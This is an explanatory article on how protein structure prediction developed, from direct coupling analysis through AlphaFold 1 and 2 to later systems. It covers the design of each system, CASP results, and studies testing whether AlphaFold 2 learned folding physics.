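A 100-residue protein has 4,950 pairs of positions with 400 independent couplings each, or about two million numbers to estimate from perhaps a few thousand sequences. A combination of amino acids that is missing from the alignment can then look impossible. To prevent this, Morcos and colleagues mixed in imaginary data in which all amino acids are equally common, and gave it as much weight as the real sequences. They then reduced each pair's couplings to one score, direct information, which is the mutual information the two columns would share if their direct coupling were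 the only link between them.

### From contacts to folds

Morcos and colleagues tested the method on 131 protein families, mostly bacterial, with at least 1,000 effective sequences each. They counted two residues as in contact if they had atoms within 8 Å of each other, and they ignored pairs close together along the chain, which are near each other however the protein folds. On average, 84 percent of the 20 top-scoring pairs in each family were real contacts. For one domain that helps bacteria start reading genes, 19 of the top 20 pairs were real contacts, compared with 13 of the top 20 ranked by mutual information.

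The difference was much larger further down the list. Half of the structures had at least 52 top-ranked pairs of which 70 percent were real contacts, compared with a median of five for mutual information. In two families where the group varied the alignment size, about 250 effective sequences were enough to get the top pairs almost entirely right.

Some of the apparent errors had biological explanations. The protein NtrC1 assembles into a ring of seven identical copies. In three of its top 20 pairs, the residues were more than 10 Å apart within one copy but within 5 Å across neighbouring copies. The enzyme FosA works as a pair of identical chains. Two of its strongly coupled residues were over 14 Å apart in a single chain, but in the assembled enzyme, one from each chain holds the same manganese ion. A third family had pairs that fitted one known shape of the domain but not another.

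Marks and colleagues then used the couplings to predict whole structures. They chose 15 proteins of known structure and computed the couplings without using those structures. They required the two residues in each strongly coupled pair to be close together, and used a separate program to predict from the sequence which stretches form helices or strands. They turned these constraints into rough three-dimensional shapes with a method developed for nuclear magnetic resonance, which also yields distances rather than positions, and refined the shapes with an ordinary force field. Distances are the same in a mirror image, so the group also had to rank the candidates by whether their helices and sheets twisted the right way.

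| Protein | Length in residues | Residues compared | Average error of top-ranked model | TM-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ras, a signalling protein | 161 | 161 | 3.5 Å | 0.70 |
| RNA-binding domain of ELAV4 | 71 | 67 | 2.9 Å | 0.57 |
| Trypsin, a digestive enzyme | 223 | 186 | 4.3 Å | 0.60 |
| Rhodopsin, a light receptor | 258 | 171 | 4.8 Å | 0.50 |
| Domain of spectrin | 108 | 47 | 4.0 Å | 0.37 |

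Rosetta's 2001 test, with its looser 7 Å standard, had succeeded on only 2 of 15 proteins above 100 residues. The errors in the table are understated because the group left out the worst-fitting residues, which made up more than half of the protein in the case of spectrin. Eight of the 15 top-ranked models had a TM-score of at least 0.5, the usual threshold for a correct overall fold. None of the models was accurate enough to show how a drug would fit.

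Half to three-quarters of a predicted contact per residue was usually enough to find the fold, which could still be recovered even if 30 to 50 percent of the contacts were wrong. The force field was then needed only to refine the final shape. The number of sequences required varied widely between proteins. When Marks and colleagues repeated the calculation with old releases of the alignment database, they predicted one protein to within 5 Å using only 170 sequences from 1999, while another needed about 6,000 to get below 4 Å. So for some proteins, the necessary data had been public for a decade before anyone used them this way.

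### AlphaFold 1

A contact map is a square grid with one row and one column for each residue and a mark wherever two residues touch. Helices and sheets make characteristic bands and lines on it, so a doubtful contact becomes more credible if it completes a line. Direct coupling analysis doesn't use these patterns, but a neural network can learn them from known structures. In the 2010s, several groups, including Jinbo Xu's, trained networks to clean up contact maps, and Xu's RaptorX-Contact passed information across the whole map. According to Quinn, this helped most with proteins that had hundreds of known relatives rather than thousands.

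DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018. Its system, now known as AlphaFold 1, predicted distances between residues instead of contacts (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020, *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*). Distances narrow down the possible shapes much further than contacts do, because a contact map doesn't distinguish residues 9 Å apart from residues 20 Å apart.

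The system started from an MSA and a Potts model fitted to it. For each pair of residues, the network received all 484 couplings (22 × 22, because this version used 22 states), a summary of their strength, and information about the two columns. It was a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, in which each layer combines the values in neighbouring cells of a grid. It had 220 blocks of layers and, according to the review *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*, 21 million weights. DeepMind trained it on about 29,000 protein domains from the PDB.

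The network divided the range from 2 to 22 Å into 64 equal bins and gave each bin a probability, rather than predicting a single distance. Narrow distributions tended to be more accurate than wide ones, so a distribution's width indicated how far to trust the prediction.

DeepMind then turned the probabilities into a potential, an energy-like score that is low for likely shapes:

V = −Σ ln[P(dᵢⱼ) ÷ P_ref(dᵢⱼ)].

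The sum runs over all pairs of residues, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between residues i and j in the shape being tested. P is the network's probability for that distance. P_ref comes from a smaller network that received the chain's length but not its sequence, and it corrects for distances that are common in any protein. If the main network gives a distance 20 percent and the reference gives it 2 percent, the pair lowers V by ln 10, or about 2.3. Of two smaller terms, one favoured backbone angles to which the network gave high probability, and the other used part of Rosetta's score to keep atoms from overlapping.

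The last step was gradient descent. Two twist angles per residue determine the backbone's shape, so the program could calculate how V would change if it turned each angle slightly. It then turned all the angles a little in the direction that lowered V, and repeated this for up to about 1,200 steps. Because a single run could stop in a poor local minimum, DeepMind did 5,000 runs for each chain at CASP, most of them starting from the best shapes found so far with their angles randomly changed.

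The average free-modelling GDT_TS rose from 52.9 in CASP12 (2016) to 65.7 in CASP13. For years before CASP12, scores for the hardest targets had stayed around 40, according to Physics Today's *Deep learning opens up protein science's next frontiers* (2021). AlphaFold 1 reached a TM-score of 0.7 on 24 of the 43 domains without a clear template, and the next best group did so on 14. These results came only partly from gradient descent, which DeepMind began using partway through the competition. Before that, DeepMind assembled fragments, as Rosetta did, but guided by predicted distances. Gradient descent did better than fragment assembly when DeepMind later ran it on the earlier targets too.

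Most of the accuracy came from the predicted distances. On 377 test proteins, the average TM-score was about 0.64, and it fell to 0.27 when DeepMind removed the distance term. Removing any of the other terms lowered the score slightly, and a final refinement with Rosetta's detailed energy function added only 0.007. The distance predictions depended on the MSA and were less accurate for proteins with few relatives. AlphaFold 2 kept the MSA as its main input but dropped the separate Potts model and the separate gradient descent step.

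### Couplings and forces

A coupling, as Quinn points out, is a statistical parameter and not a measured force. A strong coupling means that the amino acid at one position has constrained the choice at another during the family's evolution. This usually happens because the two residues touch, but the cause can also be contact with a neighbouring chain, as in NtrC1, or a shared metal ion, as in FosA.

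Couplings contain some chemistry. Positive values for K–E and E–K suggest that two residues attract each other by charge. *adabmDCA 2.0* (2025), a software package for direct coupling analysis, cites work that uses such models to predict the effects of mutations and to design enzymes, so the couplings hold more than a list of contacts. But a mutation can score badly because it weakens the fold, damages the active site or stops the protein binding a partner, and the score alone doesn't show which. Couplings also don't show when a contact forms, since two contacts can have equally strong couplings even if one forms at the start of folding and the other at the end.

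AlphaFold 1's potential applies to only one protein, and nearly all of it consists of predictions about the finished structure. Its lowest point is meant to be the native state, but it is not a physical energy function. It gives no melting temperature or folding time, whereas the Anton simulations of FiP35 gave both, although the melting temperature was well off. *Protein folding in the modern era* (Mullane, 2020) therefore goes too far in treating the potential as equivalent to the free energy in Anfinsen's hypothesis.

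The shapes that appear during gradient descent aren't a folding pathway either. The calculation doesn't simulate time or thermal motion, and the starting angles already contain many of the helices and strands. The nearest equivalent in folding theory is a Gō model, which takes the native arrangement from a known structure, whereas AlphaFold 1 had to predict it. Both assume that this arrangement is favourable, and neither can explain why the sequence makes it so.

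## How AlphaFold turns a sequence into a structure

AlphaFold 1 worked in separate stages, with a Potts model, a network that predicted distances, and gradient descent. For AlphaFold 2, DeepMind built a single network that takes the alignment as input and outputs the positions of the atoms. Training can therefore adjust every weight in the network to reduce the error in the final structure, which is called end-to-end training. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. According to the slides from Jumper's Nobel lecture (2024), the team spent some time after AlphaFold 1 predicting structures without evolutionary data, to work out how to build physics into the network.

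ORF8, a small protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, is a useful example to follow through the system. It was a target in CASP14, the 2020 round, where the organisers scored predictions on 106 of its residues. It has few known relatives, and its structure was unusually hard for AlphaFold 2 to predict.

### Relatives and templates

The program first searches four databases for sequences related to the target and lines them up in an MSA. One of them, the Big Fantastic Database (BFD), contains 2.2 billion protein sequences in about 66 million families. Many come from metagenomics, in which researchers sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil or seawater without knowing which organisms it belongs to. For ORF8, the search found only a few dozen sequences, according to Bouatta and colleagues.

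A second search looks in the PDB for up to four templates. *The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026), a line-by-line guide with working code, estimates that templates add only a point or two of accuracy on average for proteins with many relatives.

The network turns these inputs into two tables. The MSA representation has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue, with a vector of 256 numbers in each cell. The pairwise representation has a cell of 128 numbers for each pair of residues, so ORF8 has 106 × 106 = 11,236 cells. The review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* describes the pairwise representation as a generalised contact map. The 128 numbers can encode a distance, an orientation or anything else that proves useful in training.

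At the start, each cell of the pairwise representation encodes only which two amino acids are involved and how far apart they are along the chain, with all separations above 32 residues treated alike. The folding trunk then adds evidence from the MSA.

### The Evoformer

The folding trunk of AlphaFold 2 is a stack of 48 blocks called the Evoformer. The blocks have the same layout but separate weights. Each block updates both tables and passes them to the next.

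Most of the updates use attention, a method from language processing in which the network calculates how much information should flow from one cell to another. Each cell produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update cell i, the network compares its query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every other cell:

score(i,j) = qᵢ·kⱼ ÷ √c + bᵢⱼ.

Here c is the length of the vectors and bᵢⱼ is an optional adjustment. The network raises e to the power of each score, divides each result by their total so that they add up to 1, and uses them as weights for averaging the values. If three cells score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79 percent of the weight and the others about 11 percent each. Distance along the chain affects the weights only if training makes it do so. This suits proteins better than AlphaFold 1's convolutional network did, because residues far apart in the sequence often touch.

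Each block begins with attention along the rows of the MSA representation, so that every position in a sequence can receive information from the other positions. The adjustment bᵢⱼ comes from the pairwise representation. If that representation already contains evidence that residues 12 and 80 are close, more information flows between columns 12 and 80. Attention along the columns then exchanges information between the related sequences at each position.

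Next the MSA representation updates the pairwise representation. For columns i and j, the network takes one vector from each column in every sequence, multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second, and averages the products over the sequences. If the vectors only recorded which amino acid each sequence has, this average would be exactly fᵢⱼ(A,B), the table of joint frequencies from which direct coupling analysis starts. AlphaFold 2 can therefore easily detect coevolution. But it learns which features of the sequences to multiply, and it repeats the operation in every block, after a step in which the pairwise representation can influence how the network processes the alignment.

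### The triangle updates

A table of distances between pairs of residues can describe an impossible structure. If residue i is 5 Å from k, and k is 6 Å from j, then i and j must be between 1 and 11 Å apart. This triangle inequality holds for any three points, but a network that fills in each cell separately may predict 20 Å for the distance from i to j. AlphaFold 1's predicted distances could conflict in this way, and gradient descent could then only produce a structure that fit them approximately.

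The Evoformer updates each pair using the other two sides of every triangle that contains it. In the simpler version of this operation, the new information for pair (i,j) is

Σₖ a(i,k) × b(j,k),

where a and b are vectors that the network computes from the cells for (i,k) and (j,k), and the multiplication goes number by number. The sum runs over every third residue k. For ORF8 that makes 106³, or about 1.2 million, combinations per update. A mirror-image version uses the cells (k,i) and (k,j). Two attention steps then do something similar, restricted to pairs that have a residue in common.

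The design makes it easy for the three sides of a triangle to influence one another, but it does not force the table to obey the triangle inequality. The network learns to make the sides consistent during training. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who peer-reviewed the paper and co-wrote the review by Bouatta and colleagues, thinks this is a general lesson. In his blog post *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, he notes that many groups, including his own, had been trying to impose the inequality mathematically, while DeepMind used it to design how information flows through the network.

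### From pairs to atoms

After 48 blocks, the structure module converts the result into coordinates. It represents each residue's backbone as a rigid triangle of three atoms, whose position t and orientation R make up the residue's frame, T. All the residues start at the same point, facing the same way.

AlphaFold 1 moved its chain by turning backbone angles, so one turn near the start moved everything after it. In AlphaFold 2, each residue's backbone triangle moves independently, so the network can correct one region without disturbing the rest. The chain may break during prediction, but the updates learned in training bring neighbouring residues back to the right distance.

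The module uses invariant point attention, which adds a geometric term to the usual score. Apart from scaling factors, the score is

qᵢ·kⱼ + bᵢⱼ − Σ |Tᵢpᵢ − Tⱼrⱼ|².

The adjustment bᵢⱼ again comes from the pairwise representation. The new term depends on distances between points in space. Residue i produces some points pᵢ in its own frame, and residue j produces points rⱼ in its own. The frames place all these points in the same space, and the score falls as the distance between pᵢ and rⱼ grows, so nearby residues influence each other most. Turning or shifting the whole protein changes neither the distances nor the scores, so the network doesn't have to learn separately that a rotated protein is still the same protein.

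After each round of attention, the module moves and turns every residue a little. It does this eight times with the same weights. A small additional network predicts the twist angles of the side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids.

Finally, the program can run a short energy minimisation in the AMBER force field, with restraints that keep the atoms near their predicted positions. This repairs overlapping atoms and distorted bonds but doesn't improve GDT_TS, so the force field only makes small corrections to the structure the network predicted.

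### The frame-aligned loss

Training needs a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, which computer scientists call a loss. An average error over the whole structure would be a poor choice for the same reason that CASP prefers GDT_TS: one misplaced part can ruin it. DeepMind's frame-aligned point error (FAPE) compares the structures from the viewpoint of every residue in turn:

FAPE = (1 ÷ 10 Å) × average over i and j of min(10 Å, |Tᵢ⁻¹xⱼ − T′ᵢ⁻¹x′ⱼ|).

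Here xⱼ is the predicted position of atom j, and Tᵢ⁻¹xⱼ = Rᵢ⁻¹(xⱼ − tᵢ) is that position measured from residue i, along residue i's axes. The primes mark the experimental structure. An atom 2 Å off contributes 0.2, and one 10 Å or 40 Å off contributes 1.

Suppose the network predicts two equal halves of a protein perfectly but gets the angle between them wrong. Half the comparisons are between atoms and residues in the same half, and these have no error. Each of the others contributes at most 1, so the loss can't exceed 0.5. Getting each half right therefore lowers the loss even before the network has learned the angle.

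FAPE also distinguishes a structure from its mirror image, which distances alone can't do. Each residue's axes have a fixed handedness, so an atom that should lie to the residue's left appears on its right in the mirror image.

DeepMind added several smaller losses. One trains the pairwise representation to predict binned distances between residues, much as AlphaFold 1 did. Another hides or alters some entries in the MSA and trains the network to restore them, which encourages it to learn how the columns depend on one another. Late in training, another loss penalises broken bonds and overlapping atoms.

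### Training and self-distillation

The PDB structures used for training were all public by 30 April 2018. DeepMind sampled chains from large families of similar proteins less often so that those families would not dominate. Each example was a crop of 256 residues, which left out much of many proteins. The main stage of training used about 10 million crops and took about a week on 128 processor cores, followed by four more days with longer crops. The finished network still predicted the structure of a single chain of 2,180 residues with its domains correctly packed.

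The PDB is small by the standards of machine learning, so DeepMind also used the network to produce training data, a method it calls self-distillation. A first version of AlphaFold 2 predicted structures for about 356,000 sequences with no known structure. The team kept the predictions that the network rated as reliable and trained a new network from scratch, taking 75 percent of the training examples from these predictions and 25 percent from the PDB.

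The team cropped the proteins and thinned out their alignments before giving them to the second network, so it had to reach the first network's answers from weaker evidence. This let it do more than copy the first network and its mistakes. Jumper and colleagues report that this method improved accuracy considerably. The 356,000 sequences became useful only because the first network had already learned from experimental structures.

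### Recycling

AlphaFold 2 runs its whole network several times with the same weights. Each pass after the first also takes in the pairwise representation, the first row of the MSA representation and the distances in the predicted structure from the previous pass. Three repeats make four passes and 4 × 48 = 192 Evoformer blocks in all.

To see how a prediction develops, the AlphaFold team froze the network and trained a separate structure module to produce a structure after each block. LmrP, a bacterial transport protein of 408 residues, had nearly its final shape after the first few blocks. For the SARS-CoV-2 protein ORF8, the network kept rearranging helices and strands until almost the last block. The final ORF8 structure scored a GDT_TS of 87. Once the alignment is ready, the network takes well under a minute on a graphics processor for a protein as short as ORF8. In that time, a molecular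 dynamics simulation of a similar-sized protein would cover less than a nanosecond of motion.

The intermediate structures show the order in which the network computes its prediction. DeepMind trained the network only on finished structures, so its training data had no examples of partly folded chains.

### pLDDT and pTM

AlphaFold 2 estimates the accuracy of its own predictions in two ways, so that biologists can tell which parts to trust.

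The first estimate, pLDDT, predicts each residue's score on the lDDT (local distance difference test), which can be calculated when the true structure is known. The test measures the distances from a residue to all the residues within 15 Å of it in the experimental structure, and finds the share of those distances that the predicted structure reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The score is the average of the four shares, so shares of 40, 70, 90 and 100 percent give 75 out of 100. The true score is available during training, so a small network can learn to predict it from the activations at the end of the structure module. On 10,795 chains released after the training cut-off, a chain's average pLDDT and its true score had a correlation of 0.76, and the best-fitting line was almost exactly y = x.

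A protein can score well on lDDT everywhere and still have its halves at the wrong angle, because each residue is judged mostly on its surroundings. The second estimate, pTM, predicts the TM-score of the whole chain. For each pair of residues, the network estimates how far residue j would be from its true position if the predicted and true structures were lined up on residue i. Then

pTM = max over i of (1/N) Σⱼ E[1 ÷ (1 + (eᵢⱼ/d₀)²)],

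where eᵢⱼ is that error, E means the average over the network's probabilities for it, N is the length of the chain and d₀ is the reference distance in the TM-score. The correlation between pTM and the true TM-score was 0.85. DeepMind added pTM after CASP14.

Both scores estimate how closely the prediction would match an experimental structure. Neither is an energy, so a residue with a pLDDT of 95 may belong to a protein that unfolds at 40 °C.

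### What happened when DeepMind removed parts

Jumper and colleagues retrained the network with various components removed, a procedure called ablation. They compared the results with three copies of the standard version on the 87 CASP14 domains and on 2,261 recent PDB chains that lacked good templates. In separate tests they kept the network unchanged and reduced its inputs or omitted the final step.

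| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Invariant point attention removed, recycling kept | Almost none |
| Only one of the two kinds of triangle update | Still high, but lower than with both |
| No self-distillation | Considerably lower |
| No BFD sequences | Mean GDT down 0.4 on CASP14 proteins |
| No MGnify (another metagenomic database) | Mean GDT down 0.7 |
| Neither BFD nor MGnify | Mean GDT down 6.1 |
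| No final AMBER step | No loss |

The first row surprised AlQuraishi most. Invariant point attention was the most admired geometric part of the design, yet without it the network could still predict an accurate structure directly from one vector per residue, as long as recycling was on. The Evoformer must have already computed most of the structure by then. Recycling seems to compensate for the missing geometry, since removing both reduced accuracy much more.

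The averages for the databases hide large differences between proteins. Most scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. Accuracy falls steeply when a typical position in the alignment has fewer than about 30 effective sequences, and having more than about 100 improves it little. ORF8, with a few dozen sequences, is near the lower threshold. Jumper and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that the network needs the MSA to find roughly the right structure early on, and can then refine that structure without much further help from the alignment.

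No single idea accounts for AlphaFold's accuracy. The ablations don't show what the network has learned, because two networks with different components can reach the same accuracy in the same way or in different ways.

### CASP14

DeepMind entered the 2020 round under the name AlphaFold2, against 145 other entries. Its average GDT_TS on free-modelling targets was 85.1, compared with 65.7 for the best predictions two years earlier. Its median across all targets was 92.4, above the 90 that Bouatta and colleagues treat as a sign of correct atomic detail.

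Jumper and colleagues also measured the error in ångströms, leaving out the worst 5 percent of residues in each domain. AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å), and the next best group's was 2.8 Å. CASP ranks groups by a total score that reflects how far their models are above average. According to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and David Baker's group, in second place, scored 92.1.

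CASP tested the network on only about 100 targets, chosen to be difficult. On 3,144 chains released after the training cut-off, none of them close to a training structure, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å. This figure includes errors in the angles between domains because it measures whole chains, so it doesn't suggest that the CASP results were luck.

John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, said of predicting the structures of single proteins that "in some sense the problem is solved". AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on five targets. Three were parts of larger complexes, whose shape depends partly on their neighbours. The other two had experimental structures from nuclear magnetic resonance, which may be less accurate than crystal structures, so experimental error could explain some of the disagreement. Bouatta and colleagues also suspect that training the network mostly on crystal structures contributed.

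### What knowledge went in

AlphaFold 2 contains a great deal of knowledge about proteins, but no theory of folding. Most of that knowledge came from structural biologists, who had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins by the time DeepMind trained the network, often spending months or years on each. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023), an essay on the Lasker Award that Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received for AlphaFold, gives much of the credit to these decades of experiments and to the statistical methods that earlier groups had developed.

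The second body of data was the billions of evolved protein sequences in the databases. Biologists already knew how to infer from them which residues are in contact, and DeepMind searched them with tools that other researchers had built.

AlphaFold's designers built geometric knowledge into the system. They fixed the shape of each residue's backbone triangle and the bond lengths in its side chain, designed the structure module to work the same way in any orientation, and arranged the Evoformer's pair updates around triangles of residues. The loss that penalizes broken bonds and overlapping atoms uses standard chemical measurements.

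AlphaFold's network has no term for electrical attraction, hydrogen bonds or the behaviour of water. It takes no temperature as input and doesn't simulate time. Jumper and colleagues point out that it forms hydrogen bonds correctly without a scoring rule for them. In one CASP14 target, it also placed the side chains around a zinc ion accurately, although it has no representation of zinc. Proteins with similar sequences in the PDB have zinc at that site, and the network reproduces the arrangement that goes with it.

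So the network didn't have to learn everything from raw data. It worked "without a theory" in the sense that DeepMind gave it no folding pathway and no full energy function, the two things that most of the physics-based work had tried to supply.

### The successors

Later systems changed the mixture, and several left out parts that had seemed essential.

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. According to Abramson (2024), it processes the MSA in only four simplified blocks and then discards it. A trunk called the Pairformer replaces the Evoformer. It keeps the triangle updates and works on the pairwise representation and one vector per residue.

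The larger change in AlphaFold 3 is at the end of the network, where a diffusion module that works on individual atoms replaces the structure module. DeepMind made this change because the structure module's triangles represent a protein backbone, which a drug molecule doesn't have. In training, DeepMind added random noise to the positions of the atoms in known structures, and the diffusion module learned to remove it. To make a prediction, the module starts with atoms in random positions and removes the noise step by step, guided by the trunk. It has no frames and no built-in way of handling rotation, so DeepMind trained it on structures in random orientations until it could handle any orientation.

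In 2022, a team at Meta released ESMFold, which replaces the MSA with a protein language model. The language model learns by predicting hidden residues in millions of separate sequences. To predict them well, it has to learn which residues tend to occur together, and Bouatta and colleagues note that such models in effect build a Potts model. ESMFold therefore still relies on evolutionary information, but gets it from the language model's weights instead of an alignment. It runs much faster than AlphaFold 2 because it skips the database search, but it was less accurate on the CASP14 targets. Its trunk keeps the triangle updates, and its structure module follows AlphaFold 2's.

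In 2025 Apple researchers published SimpleFold, which drops the triangle updates and the pairwise representation as well. It consists of general-purpose transformer blocks (attention layers like those in chatbots and image generators) and takes its input from Meta's language model. It produces coordinates by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns to move each atom from a random starting point to its final position. The largest version has 3 billion weights, and Apple reported accuracy competitive with the best systems on standard tests.

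| System | Source of evolutionary information | Main network | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | MSA, in all 48 blocks | Evoformer with triangle updates | Rigid frames |
| ESMFold | Protein language model | Trunk with triangle updates | Rigid frames |
| AlphaFold 3 | MSA, in four blocks | Pairformer with triangle updates | Diffusion over atoms |
| SimpleFold | Protein language model | General-purpose blocks | Flow matching over atoms |

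SimpleFold shows that a network can predict structures without special geometric parts, at least when it has millions of structures to learn from. It is less clear that the geometry in AlphaFold 2 was unnecessary, because Apple trained SimpleFold on about 9 million predicted structures in addition to the PDB. Those predictions came from AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, which both have triangle updates, so some of what DeepMind built into its network may have reached SimpleFold through these examples.

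In May 2026 Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released ESMFold2. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report that it builds on a language model trained on billions of proteins. Biohub says it beats AlphaFold 3 at predicting complexes, including antibodies attached to their targets. Biohub also used ESMFold2 to design new antibodies and other binding proteins, a high proportion of which worked in the laboratory. Outside scientists were impressed but had reservations. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University, who worked on AlphaFold 2, wanted to know how well it handles proteins very different from known ones, something the first ESMFold did not do especially well. Sergey Ovchinnikov of MIT noted that other models also predict interactions well, including some that Biohub had not directly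 compared with ESMFold2.

Isomorphic Labs claims a bigger advance for its system, IsoDDE. The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap* reports that the company says IsoDDE doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on drug-like molecules bound to proteins unlike those in the training data. IsoDDE is proprietary, so other groups can't easily check this.

### Later CASP rounds

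DeepMind did not enter CASP15 in 2022, but the most successful groups had adapted AlphaFold 2. Their gains on single proteins were modest. Moult explained in Newslanes' *After AlphaFold* (2022) that accuracy was already too high to improve much. The organisers put more weight on complexes of several proteins, and added tests on drug molecules and on proteins that take several shapes. In CASP16, two years later, the assessors considered predicting the folds of single domains nearly solved, while complexes remained much harder.

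CASP17 ended with a meeting in Rome in November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, say that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including the prediction of single proteins, complexes, and the number of copies of each chain in a complex. The team's system, EnsembleFold, gathers additional evolutionary data, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their structures. Their information came from the Tianjin centre, so the report is weaker evidence than a published assessment, and it gives rankings but not the improvement in accuracy since 2024. It suggests that evolutionary sequences still help, and that choosing among candidate structures, a weakness of Rosetta in 2001, still matters.

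### The database and the end of the AlphaFold team

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code in 2021 and started a free database of predictions with the European Bioinformatics Institute. The database now has more than 200 million structures, about a thousand times as many as the PDB. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that almost two million high-confidence complexes have been added. Biohub's atlas, made with ESMFold2, has 1.1 billion structures. Ovchinnikov regards it as a supplement to the AlphaFold database, not a replacement.

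Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2. In the summer of 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Jumper had announced in June that he was moving to Anthropic, an AI company. According to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, other members had gone to Isomorphic Labs or to projects on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. A DeepMind spokesperson told Randolph (*Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, 2026) that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. Moult was not surprised, since DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and passed it. The AlphaFold database and public prediction server remain available.

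## Whether AlphaFold learned the physics of folding

DeepMind gave AlphaFold 2 no full energy function, but the network might have learned something equivalent in training, or it might have learned only regularities in the PDB and in sequence alignments. Researchers have tried to determine which by examining its outputs on unusual inputs and by comparing its predictions with measurements not used in its training.

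### The decoy test

AlphaFold 2 predicts most proteins badly without an alignment. This is odd if it has learned physics, since by Anfinsen's hypothesis the sequence alone should be enough. Physics-based prediction needs both an energy function and a search, and *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) suggests that AlphaFold 2 has learned an approximate energy function but can't search widely with it. On this account, coevolution replaces the search by putting the prediction near the right shape. The later layers then make small improvements, much like the gradient descent in AlphaFold 1.

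If Roney and Ovchinnikov are right, the network should be able to tell good structures from bad ones without an alignment, as long as it is given candidate structures from another source. They tested this on 133 proteins of known structure, each with thousands of decoys, which are computer-generated models of varying quality. For each decoy, they entered the protein's sequence as usual and put the decoy in the template slot. They replaced the template's sequence with blanks and deleted its side chains beyond the first carbon atom, so the decoy gave the network a backbone shape but no information about which amino acids belonged on it.

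The network returned a structure with its usual confidence scores. Roney and Ovchinnikov scored the decoy by multiplying the pLDDT, the pTM, and the TM-score between the decoy and the network's output. They included the TM-score because the network sometimes alters the decoy, and its confidence then applies to the altered version. If the network turns a poor decoy into a good structure, its confidence may be high, but the low TM-score between the two lowers the decoy's score.

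The study compared AlphaFold 2 with Rosetta's energy function and with DeepAccNet, a neural network built to estimate the accuracy of protein models. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranked a protein's decoys (candidate structures) exactly in order of quality.

| Method | Average rank correlation with decoy quality | Average TM-score of the top-ranked decoy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, no alignment | 0.925 | 0.933 |
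| DeepAccNet | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta energy function | 0.760 | 0.901 |

All three methods usually ranked a good decoy first, so the last column differs little, but AlphaFold 2 ordered the remaining decoys much better than the other two. It could recognise structures that it could not produce, since its own predictions for these proteins, made without an alignment or a template, had an average TM-score of only 0.408.

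Roney and Ovchinnikov repeated the test on CASP14 targets, using the 150 best models that automatic servers had submitted for each. AlphaFold 2 chose better models than any method entered in the contest's category for judging model accuracy.

They also tried supplying the missing search. One copy of AlphaFold 2 generated candidate shapes, a second copy scored how well the real sequence fitted them, and the program adjusted the first copy's input to raise the second copy's confidence. This improved the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins, compared with running AlphaFold 2 directly on the sequence. Some searches got stuck on wrong shapes, but the second copy's confidence in them was low, so the search was at fault and not the scoring. In their commentary on the work, *Machine-Learning Model Reveals Protein-Folding Physics*, Nourmohammad, Pun and Visani judged the hypothesis likely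 to be correct.

### Other ways to get the same ranking

AlphaFold 2 may instead have memorised the structures. The 133 proteins had known structures, and many were probably in its training set. The score of 0.408 shows that the network couldn't reproduce these structures from the sequence alone, but a nearly correct decoy might have been enough of a cue for it to recognise them. The CASP14 result is evidence against this, because those structures were not public when DeepMind trained the network, although some of the targets had relatives whose structures were. Memorisation does seem to matter for proteins that switch between two different structures, as Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) concluded in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*.

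DeepMind also trained the confidence scores to estimate how similar a prediction is to the experimental structure, so ranking decoys is close to a task the network was trained on. A network could rank decoys well by learning which backbone shapes usually go with which sequences in the PDB. Its score would then be statistical, like much of Rosetta's. Calling the score an "energy function" is justified only if it still behaves like an energy in cases unlike the training examples.

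A single mutation can destabilise a protein while leaving the predicted fold the same. Roney and Ovchinnikov used published measurements of how well β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down penicillin, works with each possible single mutation. The rank correlation with these measurements was 0.51 for AlphaFold 2's confidence and 0.62 for Rosetta's calculated stability changes. Neither could be expected to reach 1, because a mutation can also harm the enzyme without affecting its stability. AlphaFold 2 was better than Rosetta at judging whole structures but worse at judging these small changes, perhaps because its training examples were nearly all stable proteins.

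Unlike an energy, AlphaFold's confidence score also depends on how the template is labelled. In a control experiment, Roney and Ovchinnikov labelled the decoy with the protein's real sequence instead of blanks, and the rankings became much worse because the network gave nearly any decoy high confidence. A chain's energy depends on its sequence and shape, so the template's label should not affect it. In training, a template with the same sequence would usually have been correct, so the network probably learned to rely on such templates. Blanking the label avoids the problem, but the score evidently reflects patterns in the training data as well as the quality of the structure.

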